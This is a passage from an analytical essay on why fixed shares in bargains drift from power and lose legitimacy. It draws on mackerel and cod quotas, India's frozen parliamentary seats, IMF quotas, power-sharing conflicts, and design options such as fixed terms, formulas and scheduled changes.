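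| Year | Advised maximum (thousand tonnes) | Sum of the quotas the parties set | Catch | Catch above advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 922 | 1,091 | 1,032 | 12% |
| 2021 | 852 | 1,199 | 1,083 | 27% |
| 2022 | 795 | 1,188 | 1,047 | 32% |
| 2023 | 782 | 1,188 | 1,057 | 35% |
| 2024 | 739 | 991 | 898 | 21% |
| 2025 | 577 | 761 | 755 (estimate) | 31% |

Since 2010, catches have exceeded ICES's advice by 39% on average. ICES attributes this to the parties setting separate quotas that add up to more than the advised catch. By 2025 the spawning stock had fallen below the level at which ICES expects it to replace itself reliably, and ICES cut its advice for 2026 by 70%, to 174,357 tonnes.

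Part of the trouble is that parties have gained larger shares by catching more. The Faroes set their own quota in 2009 and tripled their recognised share within five years. Iceland, which once got 0.31%, now has a recognised claim of 12.5%. If past catches strengthen a claim, every party has a reason to overfish before the next negotiation. Stokke describes Iceland doing something similar in the Barents Sea in the 1990s, when it counted the catches of Icelandic-owned ships under foreign flags, presumably to build up a record. Hume objected to renewing ownership by present possession for the same reason. The cod split gives Norway and Russia no such incentive, because neither can raise its share by fishing more. This is probably the best argument for a fixed share to be drawn from the two fisheries.

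### A deal among four

On 15 December 2025 the UK, Norway, the Faroe Islands and Iceland agreed on shares among themselves. The UK government's *Agreed Record of Fisheries Consultations* (2025) gives Norway 28.24%, the UK 25.36%, the Faroes 13.35% and Iceland 12.5%. After transfers among the four, Norway has 26.4% and the UK 30.55%. The four regretted not reaching a deal with all six coastal parties, which also include the EU and Greenland. Their agreement runs through 2028 and then continues until one of them gives 12 months' notice, so it pauses the bargaining more than it settles the shares permanently.

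The four also set the 2026 total at 299,010 tonnes, 72% above the advice. ICES had listed this figure among its alternative scenarios, with a 57% chance that the stock would still be below its limit in 2027, compared with 50% under the advice. *European Commission warns of 'irreversible damage'* (2025) reports that the Commission warned of such damage and said catches could pass 400,000 tonnes once other fleets took their share. The EU fishing industry objected to the division, saying the four's 79.45% share left too little for the EU, as World Fishing reported.

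Even so, the deal reduced the excess. The Scottish Government's *UK, Norway, Faroe Islands and Iceland reach mackerel arrangement* (2025) puts the cut in fishing at 9.23% of the total. According to figures in World Fishing, the coastal parties' claims would still come to about 107.5% of the total, down from almost 118%. That excludes Russia, which fishes mackerel mostly in international waters and set itself a 2026 quota of 67,548 tonnes, or 22.5% of the total. With Russia included, the claims came to about 130%.

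The other parties then acted against Russia. The North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission, which regulates fishing in international waters, capped Russian mackerel catches there at 1,495 tonnes, 0.5% of the total. The measures took effect on 28 August 2026. They bar other members' vessels from refuelling ships carrying Russian mackerel above the limit, or taking fish from them at sea, according to The Brussels Times' *EU-led restrictions slash Russian mackerel catch limits in tough new crackdown* (2026). The EU, the UK and Iceland also apply the restrictions in their own waters and keep these ships out of their ports (Perishable News, *The European Commission Welcomes NEAFC Measures on Mackerel*, 2026). Two months later, Norway and Russia met in Istanbul and agreed on cod. Evidently, a dispute over one stock doesn't have to spread to another, at least when the other already has an accepted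 division.

In September 2026 ICES advised a maximum mackerel catch of 352,938 tonnes for 2027, 102% more than for 2026, according to Strong's *Industry welcomes mackerel stock increase* (2026). Scottish fishers took this as proof that the four governments had been right to set a higher total. Following the new advice would still mean an 11% cut in catches, according to Le Courrier du Vietnam's *Maquereau* (2026), which implies that boats were taking nearly 400,000 tonnes in 2026, more than twice the advised amount. The coastal states still disagree about how to divide the quota, according to Jonassen's *North Atlantic Mackerel Catch Advice More Than Doubles* (2026). A growing stock could make a settlement easier, because a party can accept a smaller percentage and still catch more fish. But it also removes the pressure of a collapse, which Østhagen and colleagues thought might be the one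 thing that could force a new bargain.

### Fixed national shares inside the EU

The EU has divided fish among many countries for over 40 years without renegotiating the shares every year. In 1983 its members gave each country a fixed percentage of each shared stock, a principle they called *relative stability*. The percentages were based mainly on what each fleet had caught from 1973 to 1978. Ministers gave extra to regions that depended heavily on fishing and to fleets that had lost access to distant waters when other countries extended their zones. Ministers still argue every year about the total catch for each stock, but the percentages determine each country's quota. As in the Barents Sea, countries can then swap quotas they don't need.

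These shares have lasted even though fish have moved, fleets have changed and the EU has taken in many new members. A member can't easily abandon the shares because they are part of EU law, the Commission can take a government to court for overfishing, and a country that wanted out would have to leave the EU. Norway and Russia have no such authority over them, and neither do the mackerel states.

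British fishers had complained for decades that the percentages reflected where boats had fished in the 1970s instead of whose waters held the fish. Brexit reopened the division, and the trade agreement that followed raised British shares in stages. For mackerel, it gives the UK 27.83% from 2026 onwards. The four-party agreement uses different figures but expressly leaves that one unchanged. The fixed shares were a prominent grievance in the Brexit campaign, though it would be an overstatement to say they caused Brexit, and the UK had to leave the whole Union to change them.

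### How far the two fisheries can be compared

The cod and mackerel states both started with an accepted division, so the two cases are not a clean comparison of frozen and unfrozen shares. The mackerel states lost their division when conditions changed, and the cod split may have lasted because nothing comparable happened to it. If so, the fisheries are better evidence of how large a mismatch an agreement can withstand than of whether freezing shares keeps parties together.

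The number of parties is an obvious difference. When two countries hold almost all of a stock, neither can replace the other with a different partner. With six, some can always make a deal and leave the rest outside. The EU, Norway and the Faroes did this to Iceland in 2014. Norway, the Faroes and the UK reached their own agreement in 2024 (IceNews, *Agreement reached for Northeast Atlantic mackerel quotas between Norway, Faroe Islands, UK*, 2024), and the 2025 agreement included Iceland but not the EU. These shifting coalitions resemble the three voters who keep overturning each other's divisions, although nobody here has to accept the outcome of a vote. The EU's internal shares suggest that fixed shares can last among many parties, provided that the parties have an authority over them and can't easily leave.

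The shared cod live mainly in two countries' waters, and each country depends on what happens in the other's. Mackerel moved into the waters of a country that had hardly caught them before and had no place in the agreement. They may move again, so a percentage that fits today could be badly wrong in 15 years. Scientists could update the shares from surveys of where the fish are, but the parties fishing mackerel also disagree about how to measure that, and each prefers the method that favours its own claim.

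Outsiders matter for the same reason. In the years since 2018 with full data, between 14% and 25% of the mackerel catch came from international waters, so any division among coastal states is vulnerable to whoever fishes there. Norway and Russia face less of this problem with cod, and they limit it by setting aside 14% of the total for third countries, including the EU and Iceland. That leaves each of them with a starting share of about 43%.

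Norway and Russia's fixed shares faced one serious test, which began around 1990 when warmer water brought cod into the Loophole, a patch of international waters between the two countries' zones, and foreign trawlers followed. Outsiders took about 50,000 tonnes there in 1994, around 7% of all the cod caught in the Barents Sea, and Icelandic boats soon accounted for three quarters of the unregulated catch. Norway and Russia at first refused to negotiate with Iceland, then offered it a small quota, and blacklisted ships that had fished there, but the fishing continued. Iceland signed an agreement in 1999 for a little less than 2% of the total, several years after the cod had begun to move back south and Icelandic catches had collapsed.

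## How fixed weights lose legitimacy

For almost four decades, British boats fished under the EU's fixed shares while British fishers complained that the shares were unfair. The division was stable, but many of the people under it didn't accept it as legitimate. The sociologist Max Weber made a similar distinction between power, the ability to get one's way despite resistance, and authority, which is power that also has legitimacy. Hartzell and Mehler (2019) use this distinction to study peace agreements in *Power Sharing and Power Relations After Civil War*.

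The political theorist David Beetham, in *The Legitimation of Power* (1991), divides legitimacy into three elements. Rulers must follow the established rules, beliefs shared by rulers and subjects must justify those rules, and subjects must show consent through actions such as voting or swearing an oath. A frozen share usually meets the first condition, since the freeze is itself a rule, but the other two weaken more over time.

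Legitimacy affects how long a share lasts, but it is hard to observe. Let $s$ be state A's share, $d$ what A could make alone, and $\ell$ the value that A places on keeping to an arrangement it considers rightful. A stays as long as

$$s + \ell \ge d$$

If $\ell$ is 8, a share of 50 holds until A could make 58 alone, but if $\ell$ falls to zero, it holds only until A could make 50. While A could make only 30 or 40 alone, A stays in either case, so B can't tell from A's staying whether A still accepts the division. Resentment may show up earlier in poor work, as it did among the sellers in the Zurich contract experiment, but the partnership can also show no sign of trouble until a small shift in power ends it.

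### Three different complaints

A weight can fall behind a party's power, its population or its contribution, and each gap supports a different complaint.

If A could win 70 but receives 50, it can complain that B keeps the other 20 only because A tolerates it. This is closer to a threat than a moral argument and is unlikely to persuade a neutral observer, but A can act on it. If state D has 60% of the people but a third of the votes, it can complain that each of its citizens counts for less than a citizen elsewhere. Most people find this hard to dismiss, so it weakens the shared beliefs behind the weights even if D has no power to change the weights. State E, which paid 55% of the costs and also has a third of the votes, can complain that it pays for what others decide, and it can stop paying.

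Adjusting vote shares to match one measure can move them further from another. If D, E and F switch from equal votes to votes by population, D's vote share rises from 33% to 60%, but E's falls from 33% to 30%, further below its share of the costs.

### How acceptance wears away

Fixed weights often start to lose legitimacy when officials forget the original reason for them or see that it no longer holds. Suppose A and B chose 50:50 because they were equals, but thirty years later A is much stronger. B can offer new reasons for keeping the split, such as precedent, but A has no particular reason to accept them.

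Eventually, a fixed division covers many people who never agreed to it. They can show consent only by complying, and compliance is weak evidence of consent when leaving is hard.

A may also start to work around the division instead of challenging it. Suppose A could make 45 alone and B 15, and the joint system still yields 100. A's half is 50, so it gains 5 by staying. If A moves some of its best engineers to its own projects and the joint yield drops to 88, its half falls to 44. A would then do better by leaving, even though it could still make only 45 alone.

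Meanwhile, B would lose more from a revision as the gap grows, so it has more reason to refuse one. The arrangement therefore becomes harder to correct as it gets more out of date.

### Jefferson, Madison and the age of constitutions

Thomas Jefferson wanted inherited rules to expire. In a letter to James Madison in September 1789, he wrote that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that each generation may use the earth but may not bind the next. From mortality tables, he calculated that half of the adults alive at any time would be dead in a little under 19 years. He concluded that every constitution and law should lapse after 19 years, and that enforcing one for longer would be an act of force. He foresaw the reply that people can always repeal a law they dislike, but argued that repeal is a poor substitute for expiry because factions and private interests can block it,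 as B can with its veto.

Madison had already made the main case against frequent revision in *Federalist* 49 (1788), which answers an earlier plan of Jefferson's for calling conventions to correct breaches of a constitution. Madison argued that each appeal to the people would imply that the government was defective, and that frequent appeals would deprive it of "that veneration which time bestows on every thing". He reasoned that all governments rest on opinion, and that people hold an opinion more firmly when they believe many others share it, which is close to Schelling's account of why a focal point holds. He also feared that each revision would stir up public passions, which would then decide the outcome. In his reply to Jefferson's 1789 letter, he added that the living inherit benefits as well as burdens, so they may fairly owe something for what earlier generations did for them.

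Jefferson thought legitimacy comes from fresh consent, while Madison thought some of it comes from age. Madison's argument is stronger for a procedure than for a share. People can grow to respect a voting procedure over two centuries without anybody becoming worse off. A fixed share may also gain respect with age, but it may meanwhile drift further from whatever once justified it.

*The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), by Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton, uses data on national constitutions since 1789. It puts their typical lifespan at about 19 years, which is also Jefferson's figure. Wars, coups and other crises ended many constitutions, but design also mattered. Constitutions lasted longer when many groups had helped make them, when they were fairly easy to amend and when they were detailed. Detail may help because it forces the parties to settle disputes at the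 start and gives more of them something to defend.

The finding on amendment supports Jefferson's worry about rules that people can't change, though small amendments are much less disruptive than the repeated fresh starts Madison opposed. The United States is an exception. Its short constitution is very hard to amend, and its courts have done much of the adapting through interpretation. These findings are correlations, so calm politics may make it easier both to include everyone and to keep a constitution. A constitution's long life doesn't prove its legitimacy either, since a dictator can leave it in force and ignore it.

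### India's frozen seats

India has kept one set of weights for 50 years. Its constitution gives each state seats in the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament, in proportion to its population, and requires parliament to adjust the allocation after every census. Parliament did so after the censuses of 1951, 1961 and 1971. In 1976 Indira Gandhi's government froze the seats at the 1971 figures until after the 2001 census. The government was asking states to slow their population growth, and those that did would otherwise have lost seats to faster-growing ones.

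The freeze had a weak claim to consent at first, because parliament passed it during the Emergency, when the government had suspended democracy. But the next government repealed much of the same amendment and kept the freeze (Patel 2026, *What the delimitation fight means and why this time is different*). In 2001 another amendment extended it until the first census after 2026. The extension's stated purpose was to motivate states to keep stabilising their populations (Surya and Sriram 2026, *Issues for Consideration*).

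The populations of India's states grew at very different rates. *Delimitation After Defeat* (Tillin, Vaishnav and Robaina, 2026) puts growth since 1971 at roughly 215% in Bihar, in the north, and 70% in Kerala, in the south. On the 2011 census figures that Surya and Sriram list, Kerala had one seat for every 1.67 million people and Rajasthan one for every 2.74 million, so a vote in Kerala carried about 1.6 times as much weight as one in Rajasthan.

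To measure the inequality across the whole country, Tillin and colleagues use an index that adds up the gaps between each state's share of seats, $s_i$, and its share of the population, $p_i$, and divides by two so that no seat counts twice:

$$M = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |s_i - p_i|$$

India scores about 8%, or 44 of the 543 seats. That is towards the high end for the lower houses of federal democracies, but well below the 27% that D, E and F would score with equal votes. Each delay has also made the division harder to correct. In a house of constant size, correcting it would have meant moving 19 seats between states based on the 2001 census and 26 based on the 2011 census. Based on projections for 2026, it would mean moving 36.

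| State | Seats now | By 2026 population, same size of house | Every state's seats raised by 50% | By 2026 population, larger house |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uttar Pradesh (north) | 80 | 91 | 120 | 139 |
| Bihar (north) | 40 | 49 | 60 | 76 |
| Rajasthan (north) | 25 | 31 | 38 | 48 |
| Tamil Nadu (south) | 39 | 29 | 59 | 44 |
| Kerala (south) | 20 | 14 | 30 | 21 |

The original reason for the freeze is now much weaker. By the national health survey of 2019–21, India's fertility rate had fallen to 2.0 children per woman, below the level that keeps a population constant, and some southern leaders now urge families to have more children. An opinion piece in Firstpost adds that fertility has fallen faster in the north than in the south, so it is no longer clear that the south should be the one rewarded for reducing it.

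Another justification has replaced it. The southern states are richer and fund a disproportionate share of the central government's transfers to the poorer north. Tillin and colleagues describe an informal bargain in which the south accepts these transfers and the north accepts the south's extra seats. The north can still object that it has too few seats for its population, but if seats were reallocated to fix that, the south could object to how much it contributes.

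### What parliament did in 2026

In April 2026 Narendra Modi's government proposed raising the maximum size of the Lok Sabha from 550 to 850 and dividing the seats among the states according to the 2011 census, the latest published. Ministers promised that no state's share would fall, but they didn't put the promise in the bill. Tamil Nadu's chief minister called the plan a "massive historic injustice". The bill won 298 votes to 230, short of the 352 needed for a constitutional amendment. Party interest also mattered, because the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party is strongest in the under-represented states and would probably have gained from a new division.

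The defeat left the old deadline in place, and the census now under way has a reference date of 1 March 2027. Once the government published the results, seats would have to be allocated by population unless parliament changed the constitution, so the south had good reason to settle before then.

The government returned in November with a bill that raised every state's seats by 50% and extended the freeze on shares to 2051. The lower house passed it on 1 December by 363 votes to 166, as Mohan (2026) reports in *Landmark delimitation Bills pass after pitched debates, reshaping India’s electoral map*. The upper house passed it two days later by 177 to 65, with support from the DMK, a leading party in Tamil Nadu. At least 14 of the 28 state legislatures must still ratify the amendment before it goes to the president. In *Delimitation Bill gets Parliament nod*, Sultan (2026) expects little difficulty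 because the BJP and its allies govern 20 states.

If the states ratify it, the weights will be based on an 80-year-old census by the time they expire. The uniform increase reduces the number of people per member in every state but leaves the relative inequality between states unchanged. The gap in seats grows. Tamil Nadu now has 10 more seats than its 2026 population would give it, and it would have 15 more in the larger house.

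In India, the fiercest protests came from the states that stood to lose from ending the freeze, not from the under-represented ones, although northern politicians have complained more in recent years. After 50 years, the protesting states regard their share as theirs, as one would expect from Hume's remark about long-held possessions. The two votes in December also count as a renewal of consent in Beetham's sense, and many members from under-represented states took part. But the new freeze covers the next 25 years, and a voter who turns 18 in 2029 will be 40 before it ends.

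### IMF quotas

Each of the International Monetary Fund's 191 members has a quota. According to Boston University's *A Challenging Imperative*, quotas determine how much members pay in and influence how much they can borrow and how many votes they have. A formula agreed in 2008 estimates what each member's share should be:

$$\left(0.5\,Y + 0.3\,O + 0.15\,V + 0.05\,R\right)^{0.95}$$

Here $Y$ is the member's share of world output, $O$ its share of international payments and receipts, $V$ its share of a measure of how much its receipts and capital flows vary, and $R$ its share of currency reserves. The fund then scales the results so that they add up to 100%. The exponent helps small members a little, since a country that is 100 times as large as another on all four measures gets only about 79 times the share.

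The IMF's quota formula is only a guide and doesn't change the quotas automatically. China produces about 17% of the world's output at market exchange rates but holds 6.4% of the quotas, roughly half of what the formula would give it. Japan holds slightly more, though its economy is less than a quarter the size of China's.

The members are supposed to review the quotas at least every five years. They last agreed to shift shares substantially in 2010, and the US Congress didn't approve that change until December 2015. The next review ended in 2020 without any increase. In 2023 the members completed the sixteenth review by raising all quotas by 50%, which left everyone's share the same. India's parliament took the same approach three years later. Proportional increases let parties act even when they can't agree on whose share should shrink.

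Even that increase stalled. Members had until November 2024 to consent to it. The IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025) announced another six-month extension, and Ethiopian Business Review's *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November* reports a further one. In April 2026 the fund was still waiting for the US Congress, according to Reuters' *IMF’s Georgieva says finalizing quota review would ensure ‘scary’ lending firepower* (2026).

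Work on the shares themselves has moved just as slowly. According to an IMF statement, the fund's executive board told the governors in 2023 that realignment was urgent, and the governors asked for possible approaches by June 2025. By April 2026 they had a list of general principles and an agreement to work on a new formula (IMF 2026).

Any change in IMF quotas needs 85% of the votes, so the United States, with 16.49%, can block one alone. Its share of the votes is smaller than its share of world output, which is about a quarter, but it would lose its veto if its voting share fell below 15%. Several European countries and Japan stand to lose more in quota shares. These countries can therefore block a revision for different reasons, without having to defend the present quotas as fair.

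The under-represented members have built alternatives. In 2014 Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa agreed to found the New Development Bank and a $100 billion pool of emergency reserves. They gave themselves equal shares in the bank, although China's economy was larger than the other four combined. China also led the creation of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which opened in 2016. China has about 26% of the votes there and major decisions need 75%, so it can veto them, as the United States can at the IMF.

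China also lends directly. Sebastian Horn and colleagues, in *China as an International Lender of Last Resort* (2023), counted about $240 billion in Chinese rescue loans to 22 countries by the end of 2021.

China would probably have become a major lender even with a fair quota, so the IMF's weights can't fully explain its lending. The alternatives haven't replaced the fund either. Members of the emergency pool need an IMF programme to borrow more than 30% of their limit, and no major member has left the IMF. China gets part of what it wants elsewhere and stays in the IMF for the rest, much as A does when it moves its engineers. The fund remains stable, but it handles a smaller share of the work it was created for.

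### When the gap turns violent

In other places fixed weights have ended in fighting. Lebanon divided its parliament six to five in favour of Christians after a 1932 census that the state never repeated. It moved to equal numbers only under the 1989 agreement that helped end a long civil war. Cyprus's 1960 constitution gave Turkish Cypriots, about 18% of the people, 30% of the seats in parliament and several vetoes. Power-sharing collapsed amid violence at the end of 1963, after the Greek Cypriot president proposed removing many of these protections.

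Both countries had other serious problems, including interference from neighbours, so neither case shows how much the weights mattered. *Power Mismatch and Civil Conflict*, by Massimo Morelli, Laura Ogliari and Long Hong, looks for a general pattern. Morelli also helped build the model of power wars in which fighting becomes more likely as the mismatch grows.

One study compared the military and political power of ethnic groups in Africa and the Middle East. It estimated military power with a statistical model trained on the characteristics of groups and the outcomes of past civil conflicts, and measured political power using existing ratings and the ethnicity of cabinet ministers. Groups with much more military than political power were 30% to 50% more likely to fight their government. The effect didn't rise in a straight line, which fits the idea that a small mismatch isn't worth a war.

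The increase is relative, and civil conflict is rare. If a group would otherwise have a 2% chance of fighting in a given year, a 50% increase makes it 3%. Over 30 years, the chance of at least one conflict would rise from 45% to 60%. The result concerns only the gap between weights and armed strength. A large population with few weapons may have a better moral complaint but be less likely to go to war over it. A group that expects to lose strength is tempted instead to fight a preventive war.

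Fixing shares can also create conflict with those who have none. Hartzell and Mehler note that power-sharing may give new groups an incentive to take up arms, since a settlement can leave out groups that weren't party to the negotiations. Iceland likewise had no share when mackerel arrived in its waters, and it responded by fishing them.

### Weights that protect the weak

Some weights are meant to differ from power, though the argument so far has treated any such gap as a fault. A minority that could win a fair share by its own strength wouldn't need a guarantee. If the Turkish Cypriots' seats had matched their share of the population, the majority could have outvoted them on everything. When a weight protects a minority, a complaint from the stronger party may only show that the protection works. Subramanian (2026), in *The Delimitation Issue in the Light of Ratios and Proportions*, similarly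 asks whether population is the only fair basis for dividing India's seats.

Many institutions build in such protection. The IMF gives each member an equal number of basic votes on top of those from its quota, so the United States has 17.42% of the quotas but only 16.49% of the votes. The IMFC (2025), the committee of ministers and central bankers that guides the fund, wants quotas to reflect members' economies better while protecting the shares of the poorest. Most federations also give small states extra weight in an upper house. In the US Senate every state has two votes, and the constitution forbids taking away a state's equal vote without that state's consent.

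This reply holds where the protected party is still weak, but it doesn't justify every weight that differs from a member's actual power. One group of 17 African countries, with several hundred million people, has 1.40% of the IMF's votes, while Belgium alone has about 1.3%. Raising China's share at Belgium's expense would take no votes from poor countries, so the need to protect them is not a reason to keep the present shares.

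A fixed weight can also come to give more protection than it was meant to. In 1790 the largest American state had about 13 times as many people as the smallest, and the ratio is now almost 70. Small states may need some defence against large ones, but it isn't obvious that they need five times the extra weight their founders bargained for.

India's south is harder to judge because it is outnumbered but rich. A strict division by population would give southerners, who speak different languages and vote for different parties, less say in a parliament that the north already dominates. But the freeze also gives some of India's most prosperous citizens more voting power than some of its poorest. Tillin and colleagues suggest making lower-house seats more proportional to population, giving the states a more equal voice in the upper house, and settling the south's complaint about money in a new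 agreement on taxes and transfers. India's upper house currently follows population more closely than that of any other federation they compared, so it offers small states little protection.

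## Fixing a rule, a term or a threshold instead of a number

Parties can avoid constant renegotiation without keeping the same number forever by fixing the number for a limited time, the method that produces it, or the conditions for reopening it. The table lists these arrangements roughly from most to least rigid.

| Design | What the parties fix | When the share changes |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen share | The number | Never |
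| Supermajority | The number and the votes needed to change it | When enough parties agree |
| Limit on mismatch | The number, up to a set gap | When the gap passes the limit |
| Fixed term | The number, until a set date | When the parties renegotiate at that date |
| Scheduled change | Today's number, a later one and the trigger for the switch | At the trigger, unless the parties block it |
| Formula | The method of calculation | When the inputs change |
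| Constant renegotiation | Nothing | When a party can win better terms |

### How long to leave a share alone

Suppose states A and B reopen their division every $T$ years. The following model is only an illustration. Each renegotiation costs $R$, and the harm in any year is $k$ times the square of the mismatch. The share that A could win drifts up or down at random with variance $v$ a year, and each renegotiation brings the mismatch back to zero. After $t$ years the expected squared mismatch is $vt$, which averages $vT/2$ over the term. The average yearly cost is therefore

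$$\frac{R}{T} + \frac{kvT}{2}$$

A longer term spreads the cost of talks over more years but lets the mismatch grow. The total is lowest at

$$T = \sqrt{\frac{2R}{kv}}$$

Let $R$ be 0.1, so that each renegotiation uses up 10 of the 100 units in a year's yield. Let $k$ be 1, which matches the one-period model of Herrera and colleagues. If power typically drifts by 2 percentage points a year ($v = 0.0004$), the best term is about 22 years. If it drifts by 10 points, the best term is about 4.5 years.

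The states could instead reopen the division only when the mismatch reaches a limit $b$, in either direction. Random drift takes $b^2/v$ years on average to get that far, and the average yearly cost becomes

$$\frac{Rv}{b^2} + \frac{kb^2}{6}$$

| Typical yearly drift | Best fixed term | Yearly cost | Best limit on mismatch | Average wait | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 22 years | 0.9 units | 12 points | 39 years | 0.5 units |
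| 5 points | 9 years | 2.2 units | 20 points | 15 years | 1.3 units |
| 10 points | 4.5 years | 4.5 units | 28 points | 8 years | 2.6 units |

The limit costs 42% less than the fixed term in every row. Under a limit, the states don't renegotiate when little has changed, and they don't have to wait when power shifts quickly. But somebody has to measure the mismatch constantly. At a drift of 2 points, the limit saves less than half a unit a year, so even modest measuring costs would cancel the benefit.

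The states don't need to find the best term exactly, since a term half or twice as long raises their losses by only 25%. Much shorter or longer terms can be much worse. At a drift of 10 points, the states lose 10.5 units a year with a 20-year term, as much as if they reopened the division every year. At a drift of 2 points, they lose only 1.2 units a year even with a 50-year term, so a long freeze is reasonable where power changes slowly.

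The model also assumes that harm rises smoothly, whereas A and B have a breaking point. With a surplus of 40, one of them does better alone once the mismatch passes 20 points. At a drift of 10 points, the chance of this happening during a 4.5-year term is about two in three. The 28-point limit doesn't help these two states either, because the partnership would probably break up before the mismatch reached it.

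### Why the best term is probably shorter

Power often moves in one direction for decades, as China's share of world output has. If A gains 2 points every year instead of drifting at random, the mismatch grows faster and the best term falls from 22 years to about 7.

The model also treats $R$ as a flat cost, but parties fight harder over a share that will last longer. Suppose part of the cost of each renegotiation rises in proportion to the length of the term. That part then costs the states the same amount per year whatever the term, so only the flat part, such as the negotiators' time, is a reason to choose a longer term. If a quarter of the 10 units is flat, the best term is 11 years instead of 22.

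The model also omits fighting that takes place before the talks begin. In an earlier example, A could spend 3 units a year to raise its fallback from 30 to 40, which would win it 5 more units a year in a new bargain. Under a 22-year term, A can wait until the last year, spend 3 units and gain 110 over the next term. If B does the same, neither gains anything. A known expiry date therefore moves the contest to the period just before the talks.

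Keeping the reopening date secret or random wouldn't help. If the division had a one-in-22 chance of reopening each year, spending 3 units would bring A an expected 5 units, so A would spend them every year instead of once in 22 years. A known date reduces spending as long as the preparations are temporary, like hiring lobbyists or running extra chips for a year. It does less to limit preparations that build up, such as the record of past catches that mackerel-fishing states use to support their claims.

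An agreement with a fixed term also needs a rule for what happens if talks on new shares fail. Nothing replaced the mackerel arrangement when it ended in 2020. Keeping the old shares in force until the parties agree on new ones avoids this gap, but then any party that gains from the old shares can stall the talks.

### Formulas and their inputs

A formula lets the share change without talks, but it doesn't remove the reasons for competing. The formula for A's bargained share, for example, gives A half a unit for each unit it adds to its own fallback. If A and B wrote that formula into their agreement, the share would always match their power and they could stop haggling, but each would still have the same reason to build up its fallback as before.

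Formulas work better with inputs that parties can't easily change, or that everyone is happy for them to increase. Population is hard to change quickly, though India's government still worried that allocating seats by population would reward states for growing. The parties also have to keep measuring the inputs, but Lebanon has not held a census since 1932.

The UK has used a formula since the late 1970s to adjust the money for public services in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which now have their own governments. It takes its name from Joel Barnett, the Treasury minister then in charge of public spending. When the UK government changes its spending on a service in England, each devolved government's grant changes by

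$$\Delta G = \Delta E \times c \times p$$

Here $\Delta E$ is the change in the UK department's spending, $c$ is the fraction of that spending on services the devolved government runs itself, and $p$ is the devolved nation's population as a fraction of England's. If health spending in England rises by £1 billion, Scotland gets about £95 million, because it runs its own health service and has about 9.5% as many people as England.

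The *Barnett formula* covers only changes in funding, so each government keeps the grant it already had. Scotland started with more money per person than England, and in principle the formula should slowly close that gap in percentage terms. If England spends £100 per person and Scotland £120, and English spending doubles, both get £100 more per person and Scotland's lead shrinks from 20% to 10%. But the gap has lasted for decades, because Scotland's population grew more slowly than England's, leaving the old grant to cover fewer people than if it had kept pace, and because ministers sometimes agreed on extra money outside the formula. In 2021 the Treasury still put Scotland's funding at about a quarter more per person than equivalent spending in England.

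Much of the argument has therefore been about the baseline. Wales is poorer and older than England, and a commission led by the economist Gerald Holtham estimated in 2010 that it needed about 115% of English spending per person. In 2016 the UK government agreed to add 5% to Wales's increases, rising to 15% once Welsh funding fell to 115% of the English level. In 2024 it agreed to add 24% to Northern Ireland's increases. Scotland gets no addition but keeps its favourable starting point.

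The governments also argue over the formula's inputs. The Treasury classifies HS2, a high-speed railway being built between London and Birmingham, as a project for England and Wales, so Scotland and Northern Ireland receive money in proportion to its cost. Wales receives none, although the line doesn't enter Wales. The Treasury makes these classifications, and no act of parliament sets out the formula. In 2017 a minority Conservative government that needed the votes of Northern Ireland's Democratic Unionist Party agreed to give Northern Ireland an extra £1 billion outside the formula.

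The formula shifts the bargaining to the baseline, the inputs and the exceptions. This probably still takes less effort than renegotiating the whole grant, because most yearly disputes concern only new money. But A and B would have to agree on a starting point as well as a method, and a bad starting point could last almost as long as a frozen share.

### Changes that happen unless someone stops them

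The parties can also agree now on a change that will happen later. Nwokora (2013), in *The Case for Dynamic Provisions in Constitutional Design*, calls a provision *dynamic* if it changes the rules on a set date, or when certain conditions hold, unless an amendment prevents it. The people who want to keep the existing rules, rather than those who want new ones, then have to gather support for an amendment.

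Suppose five states need four votes to amend their treaty, and three of them want new shares. If the treaty schedules no change, the three are one vote short and the old shares stay. If it already schedules the new shares, the two opponents need four votes to stop them and have only two. The drawback is that two states can also block the repeal of a scheduled change that the other three have come to oppose.

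Nwokora sets three conditions for such a provision. First, it must do better than any fixed rule, including a compromise between the old and new rules. This requires that the parties' needs change in a way they can foresee. Second, the parties must have a reason to accept the provision at the start. Third, it must survive attempts to cancel it, so Nwokora would make it harder to repeal than an ordinary law.

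One of Nwokora's examples is a new democracy that elects its parliament by plurality, so that the candidate with the most votes wins each seat, and switches to proportional representation after 20 to 50 years. Plurality voting would first push small factions to merge into a few stable parties, and proportional representation would later give voters more choice. But if two big parties were writing the constitution, both would prefer to keep plurality voting permanently, while many small parties would want proportional representation from the start. Nwokora estimates that with three or four parties, they would be roughly indifferent and so might accept the switch.

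Future changes in shares are usually hard to schedule because A and B can't predict how their relative power will change. If power drifts at random, they have no basis for setting a different share for a later year. But if both expect A to gain 2 points a year, they can write yearly increases into the agreement instead of renegotiating, much as the trade agreement after Brexit raised Britain's fishing shares in stages. Each increase slightly reduces B's share, so B will want something in return at the start, unless it expects A to leave without the increases.

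The scheduled change may also never happen, because those who gain from the old number can find the votes to keep it, as they did in India's parliament in 2001.

A condition can replace the date, but the parties then have to agree on when it holds. The political scientist Giovanni Sartori proposed a system in which parliament chooses the government, but a strong president takes over for the rest of the term if parliamentary government fails. Nwokora notes that "failure" is hard to define, since the party behind a policy and its opponents will disagree about whether it succeeded. A clearer trigger is that the government has collapsed and parliament can't form another.

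A limit on mismatch has the same problem, but worse, because nobody can observe what share A would win without bargaining. Norway's and Iceland's figures for Iceland's fair share of the mackerel were 11 points apart, almost as much as the 12-point limit in the table. A and B would do better to tie the limit to something they can count, such as each side's chips, even if that measure tracks power less closely.

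The limit also makes the last point of mismatch very valuable. If A and B reset the shares once the mismatch reaches 12 points, A gains nothing at 11 points but 12 units a year at 12. Both will spend heavily, A to reach the limit and B to prevent it. They could weaken this motive by correcting only the part above the limit, so that a mismatch of 13 points moves one unit. But once the mismatch is near the limit, they would have to make small corrections repeatedly.

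### Burundi's review of its ethnic quotas

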